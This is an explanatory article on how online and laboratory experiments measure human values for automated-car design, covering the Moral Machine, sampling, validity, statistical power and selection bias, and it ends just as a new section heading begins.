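# Online and Laboratory Experiments for Measuring Human Values in Machine Design

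## What is measured, and by which kinds of study

Experiments on human values for machine design question or observe people to find out how an automated system should behave when its behaviour helps some people and harms others. The results matter to makers of automated cars, regulators, and companies whose chatbots must answer contested questions. The methods come from experimental psychology and survey research. Some researchers question anyone who visits a website, while others bring a couple of hundred people into a laboratory or pay a polling firm to find a cross-section of a country. How far a designer can trust the results depends on what the study measured and who took part.

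One design question is whether an automated car should give any weight to the age of the people it may hit. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the federal transport minister, declared it impermissible to distinguish between people by personal features in an unavoidable accident. iMOVE Australia, a transport research body, lists age first among those features in its summary of the rules. An engineer who wants to know whether the public agrees must first decide what "agrees" means, because a study could measure at least four different things.

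### Judgement, rule, product, conduct

The most familiar measure is a judgement about a case. Respondents see a picture of a child in one lane and an old man in the other, and say which of them a self-driving car should hit. The Moral Machine, a public website, gathered more than 40 million judgements on such dilemmas, and people generally preferred the car to endanger the older person, according to the summary in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*.

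A person's choice in a particular case can differ from the general rule they prefer. Someone may choose to save the child in a picture and still object to software that ranks pedestrians by age, or to a law that requires such software. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) provides good evidence of a similar gap on a related question, whether a car should protect its passengers or pedestrians. It reports six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a later survey about enforcing such sacrifices by law, average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even where the car would save ten people.

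Acceptance of a product can also differ from moral approval of it. Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to imagine riding with a family member and to rate, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to buy each type of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths, although participants considered the second car more moral. Liu and Liu found a similar preference in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, where participants were more willing to use passenger-protecting cars and to pay extra for them. The pattern is not universal. In *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, Sui (2023) surveyed 460 people in China and found that 44% said they would buy a car that sacrificed the few for the many and 42% a car that put its owner first. All of these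 studies measured stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose, rather than actual purchases.

Conduct is what people do at the wheel. Researchers study it in simulation because they cannot run the experiment with real lives at risk. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) put people in Germany into a virtual-reality car and gave them four seconds to choose between two lanes with a person in each. About 90% of the 189 participants in the final sample spared a child, whether the other lane held an adult or an elderly man, and 72% spared the adult rather than the elderly man. The screen went black five metres before impact and no one was in danger, so the study measures conduct only in a weak sense. The participants' choices still conflict with the German rule on age. Bergmann and colleagues do not conclude that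 the rule is wrong, since people's behaviour cannot by itself establish how a car ought to act.

In another virtual driving study from Osnabrück, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) found that drivers spared the larger number of people. The avatars differed in age, but variables other than number had only limited influence. This result and that of Bergmann and colleagues can both hold, because Bergmann and colleagues tested age with one person against one person, while Faulhaber and colleagues also varied the size of the groups. Age may decide the choice when the numbers are equal but be outweighed when they differ. If so, whether people care about age can't be answered until the designer specifies what else differs between the lanes.

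### Five kinds of study

Researchers can collect any of these measurements in five ways. A laboratory study brings participants to a place that the researcher runs. A paid panel is a pool of registered people whom researchers pay per study. A volunteer website is open to anyone who visits, and participants are unpaid. In a quota sample, researchers recruit set numbers of people from groups such as women or people over 60, without random selection, so that the sample matches the population on a few traits. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

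Cost drives much of the choice between kinds of study. Bonnefon and colleagues paid participants 25 cents each, or around $500 for all 1,928 people in their six surveys. That rate is now dated. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), who defend online recruitment against its critics, pay at least the equivalent of $12 an hour. They argue that a rigorous online study need not cost less than one in person, because researchers spend the money on design and checking instead. Bergmann and colleagues needed about 14 minutes of headset time per person, which comes to about 44 hours for 189 people, not counting briefing, fitting the equipment or the people who dropped out.

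| Kind of study | Who answers | What the researcher controls | Usual size | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | People who can come in, often students | Equipment, surroundings, timing, instructions, random assignment | Tens to a few hundred (Bergmann and colleagues: 189) | Staff, rooms and equipment; course credit or a fee |
| Paid panel | Registered people who pick studies for pay | Wording, random assignment, entry filters | Hundreds to a few thousand (Bonnefon and colleagues: 182 to 451 per survey) | From cents for a short survey to $12 an hour or more |
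| Volunteer website | Anyone who finds the site and likes the task | Wording and random assignment, but hardly who comes | Anything up to millions | Building and publicising the site; almost nothing per extra answer |
| Quota sample | People who fit a place that is still open | As for a paid panel, plus the mix on chosen traits | About 1,000 to 2,000 | Panel pay plus the provider's fee |
| Probability sample | Those whom a random draw picks and who agree | Wording, random assignment, who receives an invitation | About 1,000 to several thousand | Usually the highest per answer |

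The sizes for quota and probability samples are rules of thumb from national polling, and both vary a good deal by country and questionnaire length.

The kinds of study can overlap, because a laboratory is a place and the other four are ways of finding people. A researcher can run a randomised experiment inside a probability sample, or bring people who are not students into a laboratory. Bergmann and colleagues did the latter in part, with 74 of their 216 participants coming from a city hall and a car inspection office. The difference between the last two rows matters because a quota sample can match a country on age, sex and region and still differ from it in whatever leads people to join survey panels. Random selection guards against that, but only to the extent that the people selected agree to answer.

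### Validity

Internal validity concerns whether what the researcher varied caused the difference that the study found. If the child had always stood in the right-hand lane and every driver had started in the left, drivers who did nothing would have spared the child, and their inaction would have looked like a preference for the young. Bergmann and colleagues ruled this out by randomising the starting lane, the position of the obstacles and the order of the trials. Sui's survey is weaker on this point. One of its four designs was a hybrid that protects the owner when the owner is at risk and otherwise saves the larger number of pedestrians, and 84% of participants said they would design a car that way, far more than chose any other option. But the survey always presented the designs in the same order, with the hybrid last. Some of its lead may come from following three options that each had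 an obvious drawback, and the data cannot show whether it does.

External validity concerns whether a finding holds for other people, places and situations. The drivers in Bergmann and colleagues' final sample were 24 years old on average, and two thirds were men. Whether 70-year-olds would steer into the elderly man as often is unknown. The purchase results raise the same problem across countries. Americans on a paid panel strongly preferred to buy the car that protected them, while Sui's Chinese participants were about evenly split. Culture, the years between the surveys, or the wording could explain the difference. Sui's car might sacrifice either its owner or a pedestrian, which is a milder prospect than the certain death of the buyer and a relative in the American survey.

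Construct validity concerns whether a question measures what it is said to measure. Bergmann and colleagues treat age as a stand-in for remaining lifespan. If drivers were weighing years of life, they should have spared a child over an elderly man more often than over an adult. The two rates hardly differed, although with both near 90% there was little room for a difference to appear. Drivers may have given children special standing rather than counting years. They may also have been protecting whoever seemed more vulnerable. The same experiment included a kneeling man, who seemed more likely to be seriously injured because his head was lower. Drivers spared him over a standing adult 62% of the time, which fits a concern for the vulnerable. But they spared him over the elderly man slightly less often (67%) than they spared a standing adult over the elderly man (72%), which is hard to reconcile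 with that explanation. A carmaker that used the 90% figure to justify writing "years of life remaining" into its software would be relying on an interpretation that the experiment did not test.

A published commentary on Bonnefon and colleagues' work, also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, makes a similar complaint about the purchase question. It argues that people's ratings of their "relative willingness" to have a car with each algorithm do not fully capture their willingness to buy one. The commentators proposed asking people separately about buying such a car themselves and about other people buying one.

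### From student pools to managed panels

For most of the period after the Second World War, participants in psychology experiments were students. The textbook chapter *Data collection* describes how university departments kept a "subject pool", typically made up of introductory psychology students who had to take part in a certain number of experiments for their course. The practice continues in research on automated cars. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes a laboratory study of 218 participants, 64% of them women, with a mean age of 25.

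*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) is the best-known criticism of narrow samples. It cites Jeffrey Arnett's count of who took part in studies in leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007. About 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates on psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues called such people WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Their main argument was that WEIRD people are also unusual. They reviewed comparative studies of vision, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and other fields, and found that WEIRD subjects were frequently outliers, which makes them one of the worst groups from which to generalise about humanity.

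The review did not deny that people everywhere share much of their psychology. It deliberately left out personal values, because researchers already expect these to vary between societies and the review focused on traits assumed to be universal. This makes its warning stronger for anyone who measures values. If even susceptibility to a visual illusion differs between populations, designers have little reason to assume that people everywhere agree on whom a car should spare.

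By then experimenters had already begun to look beyond the campus for participants. Cuskley and Sulik trace the term "web experiment" in psychology to 2000. The Psychonomic Society's *Online data collection* recounts that early adopters valued the chance to collect far more data, and that many of them built poor experiments. Some used study titles that revealed the result they hoped to find, and others used menus with an answer already selected.

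With Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), researchers no longer had to attract visitors themselves. Amazon launched it in 2005, and its workers were paid for small jobs such as labelling data and transcribing speech (TechRepublic, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, 2026). Psychologists found that the same workers would answer questionnaires, and a study that once took months could be finished in a day. They also found that most classic laboratory effects could be reproduced online. One set of online experiments cited in *Data collection* reproduced a group of standard results in cognitive psychology, except for those that depended on flashing an image for less than 50 milliseconds. By 2015 more than a third of the studies in top journals of social and personality psychology ran on crowdsourcing sites, and another third still used undergraduates.

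MTurk was only a marketplace. Cuskley and Sulik compare recruiting on it to hiring the first people who answer a classified advertisement, and using a service that screens participants to hiring through an agency. Researchers worried about inattentive and dishonest answers moved towards screening services such as CloudResearch, which filtered MTurk's workers, and Prolific, whose founders built it for academic research. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers in July 2026. It shut the site permanently on September 30 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026) and gave no specific reason for the closure. Much of the published evidence on automated cars, including Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, therefore comes from a participant pool that researchers can no longer sample.

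### Describing a population and testing a cause

A study can aim to describe a population, for example by estimating what share of Germans would accept a car that takes age into account. It can also test a cause, such as whether making one of the pedestrians a child changes what people choose. An unrepresentative sample is a much bigger problem for the first aim than for the second.

A population can be divided into groups, where *p* is a group's share of the population, *s* is its share of the sample, and *y* is the proportion of the group that approves of some action. If participants answer as the rest of their group would, the error in the estimated level of approval is the sum of (*s* − *p*) × *y* over all groups. The error in an estimated causal effect has the same form, but with *y* replaced by *d*, the change in approval that the feature produces within the group. Because the differences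 *s* − *p* always add up to zero, the error in the effect is zero if *d* is the same in every group, however much the sample's mix of groups differs from the population's.

Suppose half of a population is young and half is old, but 90% of a sample is young. Respondents are asked whether they approve of a car swerving to save someone, at some risk to its passenger. When the car saves an adult, 60% of the young and 40% of the old approve, and when it saves a child, 80% and 60% do. True approval in the child case is 70%, but the sample estimate is 78%, which is 8 points too high. Saving a child instead of an adult raises approval by 20 points in both groups, so the sample estimate of this effect is correct. If it raised approval among the old by only 5 points, from 40% to 45%, the true average effect would be 12.5 points, but the sample estimate would be 18.5. The skewed sample would then be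 misleading about the effect too, though looking at the two age groups separately would show why.

Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys contain both kinds of claim. In the first survey, 76% of respondents approved of sacrificing one passenger to save ten pedestrians, which is a level. The 95% confidence interval, 69 to 82, covers sampling error but not the ways MTurk workers differed from other Americans. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100, and average approval of the sacrifice rose from 23% for a single pedestrian to rates in line with the first survey's 76%. That rise is an effect, and approval would probably rise in most other populations too. A regulator who wants to know whether most citizens would accept a rule needs the level, and therefore a sample that resembles the citizens. An engineer who wants to know whether the number of pedestrians matters to people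 can learn a good deal from a paid panel, as long as the effect is similar in people outside the panel. Henrich and colleagues' review consists largely of cases in which researchers wrongly assumed such similarity.

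## What a very large online sample makes possible

Most experiments on automated cars have had a few hundred participants and varied one or two features. A designer may want to know about many features at once, how they combine, and whether people in Brazil weigh them as people in Japan do, which requires far more responses. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known attempt to collect them, using a public website called Moral Machine.

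### How the Moral Machine works

A visitor to the site sees a self-driving car whose brakes have just failed. Two pictures show what happens, including who dies, if the car stays on course and if it swerves. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of them. There is no option to stop the car, which puzzled some visitors. A session has 13 dilemmas, and people can leave partway through or play as many sessions as they like.

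Software assembles each dilemma from 20 characters, including a boy, a pregnant woman, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog, and puts between one and five of them on each side. Awad and colleagues studied nine factors. Six concern the characters: humans or pets, more or fewer, young or old, female or male, fit or large, and high or low status. Each session has two dilemmas about each of these six, plus one in which the software picks the characters entirely at random. The other three factors vary at random within the dilemmas: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

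There are about 26 million possible dilemmas. For dilemmas about age, the software starts from six pairs of characters of the same sex: boy and man, man and elderly man, boy and elderly man, and the three female equivalents. It draws between one and five pairs, with repeats allowed, and puts all the younger characters on one side. There are 6 ways to draw one pair, 21 to draw two, 56 to draw three, 126 to draw four and 252 to draw five, for a total of 461. Counting the same way across all six character factors gives 1,421,927. Each can appear in 18 settings (two for swerving, three for who is in the car, three for the crossing signals), so the exact total is 25,594,686.

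The site had collected 39.61 million decisions when Awad and colleagues analysed them, or about one and a half per possible dilemma, but they were spread very unevenly. About 6.1 million decisions (two in every 13) concerned age, where only 8,298 dilemmas are possible, so each came up more than 700 times on average. A similar number concerned group size, where 21 million dilemmas are possible, so most of those can never have been shown. The experiment was designed to estimate how much each factor matters on average, and with so many dilemmas unseen, it can't show what people would choose in every situation.

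The Moral Machine site randomly decides which group stands in the car's path, so a tendency to spare the young must come from the characters' age. Bergmann and colleagues' driving study used random assignment for the same purpose. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) describes the site as a tool for massive online experiments because it combines random assignment with easy access and the ability to scale up.

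### Calculating the effect of one feature

The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, meaning that people choose between options whose features vary at random. For the analysis, Awad and colleagues used a framework that Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proposed in 2013. Its main quantity is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its features changes. In the Moral Machine, "choosing" a group means sparing it. For age, the formula is:

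AMCE = sum over all *b* of *w*(*b*) × [P(spared, if young and *b*) − P(spared, if old and *b*)]

Here *b* is a combination of the other features, such as crossing on a red light, and *w*(*b*) is the weight the researcher gives to that combination. The weights add up to 1.

To see how the calculation works, suppose 400 people each judge one dilemma between a young pedestrian and an old one. In 200 of the dilemmas there are no crossing signals. In 100, the young pedestrian has a green light and the old one a red light, and in the other 100 the signals are reversed.

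| Signal facing the pedestrian | Young pedestrian spared | Old pedestrian spared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.60 |
| Green | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.30 |
| Red | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.30 |

Half of the pedestrians faced no signal, a quarter faced a green one, and a quarter faced a red one. Weighting the effects by these shares gives an AMCE of being young of 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.45. Counting the choices gives the same answer, since people spared the young pedestrian in 290 of 400 dilemmas (72.5%) and the old one in 110 (27.5%), a difference of 0.45.

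The same answers also give the effect of crossing legally. In the 200 dilemmas with signals, people spared the pedestrian with the green light 150 times and the one with the red light 50 times, so the AMCE is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Conjoint experiments are efficient mainly because every answer counts towards every feature that varied in that dilemma.

If the researcher in this example gives the three signal conditions equal weight, the AMCE of being young falls from 0.45 to 0.40, although no one has changed their answer. An AMCE therefore depends on both people's preferences and the mix of situations in which the researcher measured them. The site showed dilemmas without signals more often than dilemmas with them, so Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to remove the imbalance. They also compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without signals, since a passenger can't jaywalk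 and a pooled comparison would have mixed the effect of being a passenger with that of crossing legally.

The choice of which characters to pair affects the size of the published effects even more. In the age dilemmas, the software always set younger characters against older ones. Awad and colleagues later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effect of age, because people can't favour the young when both groups are equally young. So a reader can compare the site's AMCEs for different factors with one another, but should be wary of comparing them with an AMCE from an experiment that used different pairings.

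### What people chose

Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The AMCE for age was 0.49. Because one group had to die, this means people spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. In Bergmann and colleagues' virtual-reality study, 90% of drivers spared a child, which would correspond to 0.80 on the same scale.

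Below these three came preferences for people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers, in that order. The weakest preference, at 0.06, was for letting the car stay on course. Awad and colleagues also used the completely random dilemmas to measure preferences for single characters. People were more likely to spare a girl on her own than an adult on their own, but only by 0.15. This figure is far below 0.49 partly because the other side of a random dilemma could hold anyone, from a cat to five doctors, and that group often determined people's choice. An engineer would therefore be wrong to treat 0.49 as the general value of youth.

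The standard error of the age effect was 0.0008. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically move if the study were repeated with new people from the same source. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.488 to 0.492, which is too narrow to draw on a chart. Six million independent answers would have given a smaller standard error, about 0.0004. The published figure is probably larger because Awad and colleagues allowed for the similarity between answers from the same person, and 2.3 million people provide less information than 39.61 million would.

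About 493,000 respondents also filled in an optional survey on their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. None of these characteristics divided people into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, although the tendency was stronger among women.

Differences between countries were more striking. Awad and colleagues calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and put them on a common scale. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the countries or groups of countries whose nine numbers were most alike, which produced three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French rule. The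 preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. People in the Southern cluster also showed a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people who cross legally hardly differed between clusters.

A small country's position in the clusters may depend a good deal on chance, because the clustering gives each country's estimates the same weight even though the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people each complete one session, they judge 202 dilemmas about age, and the standard error of their country's age effect is about 0.06. An estimate of 0.49 could then easily come from a country where the true figure is 0.40 or 0.58. With 448,125 people, the standard error would be below 0.001.

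Across 72 countries, those that differed more from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, also tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine preferences (a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match). In countries with greater economic inequality, people tended to distinguish more sharply between high-status and low-status characters (a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries). Chance can't explain this broader pattern, because random noise would weaken such correlations. Awad and colleagues take the correlations as support for the data despite the self-selected sample. That is reasonable as far as noise is concerned, but the correlations are weaker evidence about selection, because the kind of person who finds the website could vary with a country's wealth and culture.

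### How many people a comparison needs

The case for a very large sample depends on how many people it takes to detect an effect of a given size. A study's power is the chance that it finds a statistically significant result when the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

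The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. *p* is the typical proportion who approve, and *d* is the difference to detect. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points when about half of people approve, *n* is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 per group and 3,140 in total. If a study split 189 people, the size of Bergmann and colleagues' final sample, into two groups and asked each person once, it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

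Suppose a carmaker knows that people in two countries favour the child, and wants to know whether the preference is stronger in one than in the other. It must compare two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. Each difference comes from only half of the sample, which doubles its variance (the square of the standard error). Subtracting one difference from the other adds their variances, which doubles the variance again. The carmaker therefore needs four times as many people to match the precision of a single difference measured across the whole sample.

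The interaction may well be smaller than the original effect. If it is half as large, the sample must grow by another factor of four, because *d* is squared in the formula.

| What the study should detect | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| A difference of 5 points | 3,140 |
| A difference of 5 points between two such differences | 12,560 |
| A difference of 2.5 points between two such differences | 50,240 |

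The 2018 statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* takes its title from the factor of sixteen between the top and bottom rows. It considers a study that has 80% power for a main effect and then looks for an interaction half the size. Such a study has about 11% power for the interaction, so roughly 110 out of 1,000 would report a significant one. All of those would exaggerate its size by a factor of at least 2.8, since a smaller estimate wouldn't reach significance, and about four would get the direction wrong. Small studies of who holds which values will therefore mostly miss real differences and overstate the ones they find.

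Other statisticians have also shown that detecting interactions can require very large samples. A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* assumes a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction of 0.6 then requires 664 people, one of 0.3 requires 2,656, and one of 0.15 requires 10,624. Data Colada, a blog about research methods in behavioural science, gives the example of a study with 100 participants, followed by a second study that tests whether some condition weakens the effect. If the condition reduces the effect by 70%, the second study needs 800 participants.

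The rule depends on how the size of an interaction is defined. Some textbooks and websites state that power is the same for interactions and main effects. This is true under a convention called effect coding if the two coefficients are equal. But equal coefficients then mean that the difference in effect between two groups is twice the main effect. For example, if a feature moves one group by 10 points and another not at all, the average effect is 5, the interaction is 10, and 3,140 people are enough. The blog post *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) argues that the reassurance about effect coding has itself become a statistical myth.

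The Moral Machine's results suggest that designers should expect to need a very large sample to detect differences between countries. According to *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, most countries agreed on the direction of the preferences and differed in their strength. If people in half of the countries had been indifferent to age, researchers could have detected that with a much smaller sample.

### Many features and many countries

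Adding features to a conjoint experiment requires few extra answers if the researcher only wants the average effect of each. The 3,140 answers needed to detect an AMCE of 0.05 for age are also enough to detect one of that size for gender or legality, provided that those features vary in the same dilemmas. The number of scenarios hardly affects the sample size needed, because randomisation balances the other features whether there are 26 scenarios or 26 million. Awad and colleagues argue that combining a dozen preferences leads to millions of scenarios and so to a sample size beyond any conventional method, but this is too strong for average effects.

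A very large sample is needed to study how features work together. Nine features form 36 pairs, and detecting an interaction within any pair takes four times as many answers as detecting a main effect of the same size. Testing whether that interaction differs between two countries quadruples the requirement again, to 50,240 answers for a difference of 5 points.

Estimating preferences separately for each country takes many answers, since a Brazilian's answer doesn't help estimate what Japanese people prefer. Detecting an AMCE of 0.05 in each of 130 countries takes 3,140 answers per country, or about 408,000 in total. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between the AMCEs of any two countries takes 6,280 answers from each, or about 816,000 across all 130. For a difference of 0.025, the total is nearly 3.3 million. The Moral Machine asked each person about age twice per session, which reduces the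 number of people required, but by less than half because one person's answers tend to agree.

A researcher who wants to compare every country with every other would need even more answers than these totals. There are 8,385 pairs among 130 countries. If no two countries differed at all, a 5% threshold would still produce about 419 significant differences by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would require three to four times as many answers.

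Awad and colleagues say that recruiting nationally representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult, and that testing nine factors in each "would verge into the impossible". Their argument is strong for the study they ran. To detect a difference of 0.025 between countries, a polling firm would have to interview at least 12,560 people in each country, even if everyone judged two age dilemmas. A typical national poll has one or two thousand respondents, and no organisation is likely to pay for polls of 12,560 people in more than a hundred countries to study hypothetical accidents.

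The case for a very large sample is much weaker for a less ambitious study. If a firm put the same 13 dilemmas to 1,000 people in one country, it would collect 2,000 decisions about age, with a standard error of about 0.02, a third of that for the smallest country in the Moral Machine analysis. Ordinary polling can therefore estimate the average effect of nine features in five or ten countries, and a regulator concerned with one country does not need 40 million decisions. A large volunteer sample is hard to replace when a study aims to compare many countries, look for small differences, or examine combinations of features, all of which Awad and colleagues wanted to do.

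### Speed, cost, reach and surprise

Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that the site went live on June 23, 2016, as a companion survey to Bonnefon and colleagues' paper on the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles, and crashed after thirty minutes. Eighteen months later it had collected 40 million decisions, and the total has since passed 100 million, according to Rahwan.me's *Moral Machine* page.

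The site's popularity was partly luck, but the team had also planned for it. They modelled the site on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. After 13 dilemmas, visitors saw which character they had spared most and how their priorities compared with other people's, and could post the summary on social media. Traffic came in bursts, including when the site twice reached the front page of Reddit and when YouTube personalities made videos of themselves agonising over the dilemmas. Volunteers took part because it was entertaining, so each additional answer cost almost nothing. Paying 2.3 million respondents the 25 cents that Bonnefon and colleagues paid would have cost $575,000. Paying them $12 an hour, assuming ten minutes per session, would have cost $4.6 million. The team still had to spend about six months designing and building the site, and then increase its capacity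 and translate it.

Translating the Moral Machine into nine more languages extended its reach, and people took part from 233 countries and territories, including many where paid panels have few or no members. A very large sample also lets researchers study uncommon groups within a country. A group that makes up 1% of respondents has ten members in a poll of 1,000, which is too few to analyse, but about 4,900 among the Moral Machine respondents who filled in the demographic survey.

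A very large sample also lets researchers test their own assumptions. An AMCE is misleading if people answer the tenth dilemma differently from the first, so Awad and colleagues estimated every effect separately for each of the 13 positions in the session. The results were very similar. Each position had around three million decisions, some 470,000 of them about age, whereas splitting a study of 200 people 13 ways would leave about 15 people in each part. They also found little difference between options on the left and right of the screen. Effects varied somewhat between phones and desktop computers but kept the same direction. People who had opened the written description of a dilemma showed stronger preferences than those who saw only the pictures, which suggests that some visitors misread the drawings and that the main reported effects are slightly too small.

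The comparison between countries, now the best-known result, wasn't part of the original plan. Awad and Dsouza write that they saw the chance for a global analysis only after noticing how many countries had substantial numbers of respondents. They then recruited two specialists in cross-cultural research, Jonathan Schulz and Joseph Henrich, who led the review that coined the term WEIRD. Researchers who pay for a sample in advance usually have to choose the countries first, and they would have had little reason to group France with Latin America.

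Unplanned findings are risky because anyone who searches a big dataset for patterns will find some that occurred by chance. A large sample reduces this risk because the researcher can search one half of the data and then check the finding in the other half. A study of 200 people is rarely large enough for this. Awad and colleagues also published their data so that others could use it to test new questions.

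### Random and systematic error

All of these gains come from having more answers, which reduces only random error. Random error arises because one sample happens to differ from the next, and it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Systematic error pushes every answer, or the whole sample, in the same direction, and it stays the same size however many people answer. It can come from who takes part, as with the Moral Machine's mostly young and male volunteers, or from a question that measures the wrong thing.

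The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its systematic error plus its variance. Suppose that half of a country approves of some rule, but a website attracts respondents of whom 55% approve, a systematic error of 5 points. With 100 respondents, the standard error is also about 5 points, and the typical total error is the square root of 25 + 25, or 7.1 points. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the total to 5.02. Increasing the sample to a million lowers the total only to 5.0002, because more respondents do not reduce the systematic error.

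A huge sample can make selection bias harder to notice, because the confidence interval reflects only random error. If the Moral Machine's volunteers favour the young by 0.05 more than the general public does, the published figure of 0.49 is too high as an estimate for the public by more than 60 standard errors, even though the interval around it is narrow. Awad and colleagues caution policymakers against treating their data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer.

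## Who takes part, and what that does to the result

Most people never visit a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Those who do may like the technology, enjoy moral puzzles or have a friend who shared the link. Selection bias arises if these people differ from everyone else on what the study measures. A very weak correlation between taking part and the answer a person would give is enough to make half a million responses almost worthless for estimating the percentage of a population that holds a view.

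### How selection turns into error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the difference between the average answer in a sample and the average in the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that took part, and σ is the standard deviation of answers across the population, which is 0.5 when half of people would say yes and half no. The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and the answer.

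The formula follows from giving each person a mark of 1 if they took part and 0 if they did not. The sample average is the average of mark times answer, divided by the average mark, which is *f*. Subtracting the population average leaves the covariance of mark and answer, divided by *f*. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the marks is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives the middle term. The derivation does not depend on why people took part, so the formula holds for both random samples and volunteers, as long as people's recorded answers are their real ones.

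In an invented example, a country has 250 million adults, half of whom approve of some rule for automated cars. A website collects answers from 500,000 of them, and ρ is 0.005, which most researchers would round to zero. Since *f* is 0.002, the middle term is 22.3, and the error is 0.005 × 22.3 × 0.5 = 0.056. The website's estimate is therefore 55.6% instead of 50%. A modest difference in behaviour is enough to produce this error, with about 22 in every 10,000 people who approve answering, compared with about 18 in every 10,000 who disapprove.

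The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error. In a large population it is approximately *f* / (1 − *f*) divided by ρ², or about 80 in this example. The 500,000 volunteers give no better an estimate of approval than 80 people drawn at random, whose standard error would also be 5.6 points. But the usual 95% confidence interval around the website's figure would be only ±0.14 points.

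Random sampling works because it keeps ρ extremely small. Meng shows that under simple random sampling the typical size of ρ is one divided by the square root of the population size, or about 0.00006 for 250 million people. When people select themselves, ρ depends on their behaviour, and there is no reason to expect it to shrink as the population grows. For a given ρ, the error therefore grows with the square root of the population, relative to the error of a random sample of the same size, which Meng calls the Law of Large Populations. If the website ran in a country of 2.5 million adults and attracted 5,000 of them, with the same ρ, its estimate would again be 5.6 points too high and its effective sample size again 80. It would lose the information of 4,920 answers, compared with 499,920 in the larger country.

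More volunteers reduce the error, because the middle term of the formula falls as *f* rises, but only if ρ stays the same. If the number of visitors grew to 5 million and people who approve were still about 25% more likely to visit, the estimate would still be 55.6%, because ρ would have risen to 0.016. Size does eventually help when a dataset covers nearly everyone. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) accepts that a 99% sample would have almost no error even if its selection were somewhat biased, but argues that even a small bias is very hard to overcome in a sample much smaller than that. In one of Meng's examples, a dataset that covers half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, has an effective sample size of at most 400 when ρ is 0.05.

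Meng estimated ρ for the 2016 US presidential election, where survey answers could be checked against the vote count. In a large online election survey, the correlation between taking part and saying that one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. Meng guessed very roughly that all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign had reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that ρ, their combined answers were about as accurate as 400 answers from a simple random sample. The margin of error was about 5 percentage points, rather than the 0.06 points calculated from the number of respondents. A response rate among Trump's supporters only a tenth of a percentage point below everyone else's would be enough to cause this.

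Researchers can't estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. They need either the true figure from an outside source or a similar study whose true figure later became known. No election or register records whom the public wants a car to spare. A researcher who measures values with volunteers therefore has to argue for a likely size of ρ, and a wide range of sizes is usually plausible.

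### Very large surveys that missed the vaccination rate

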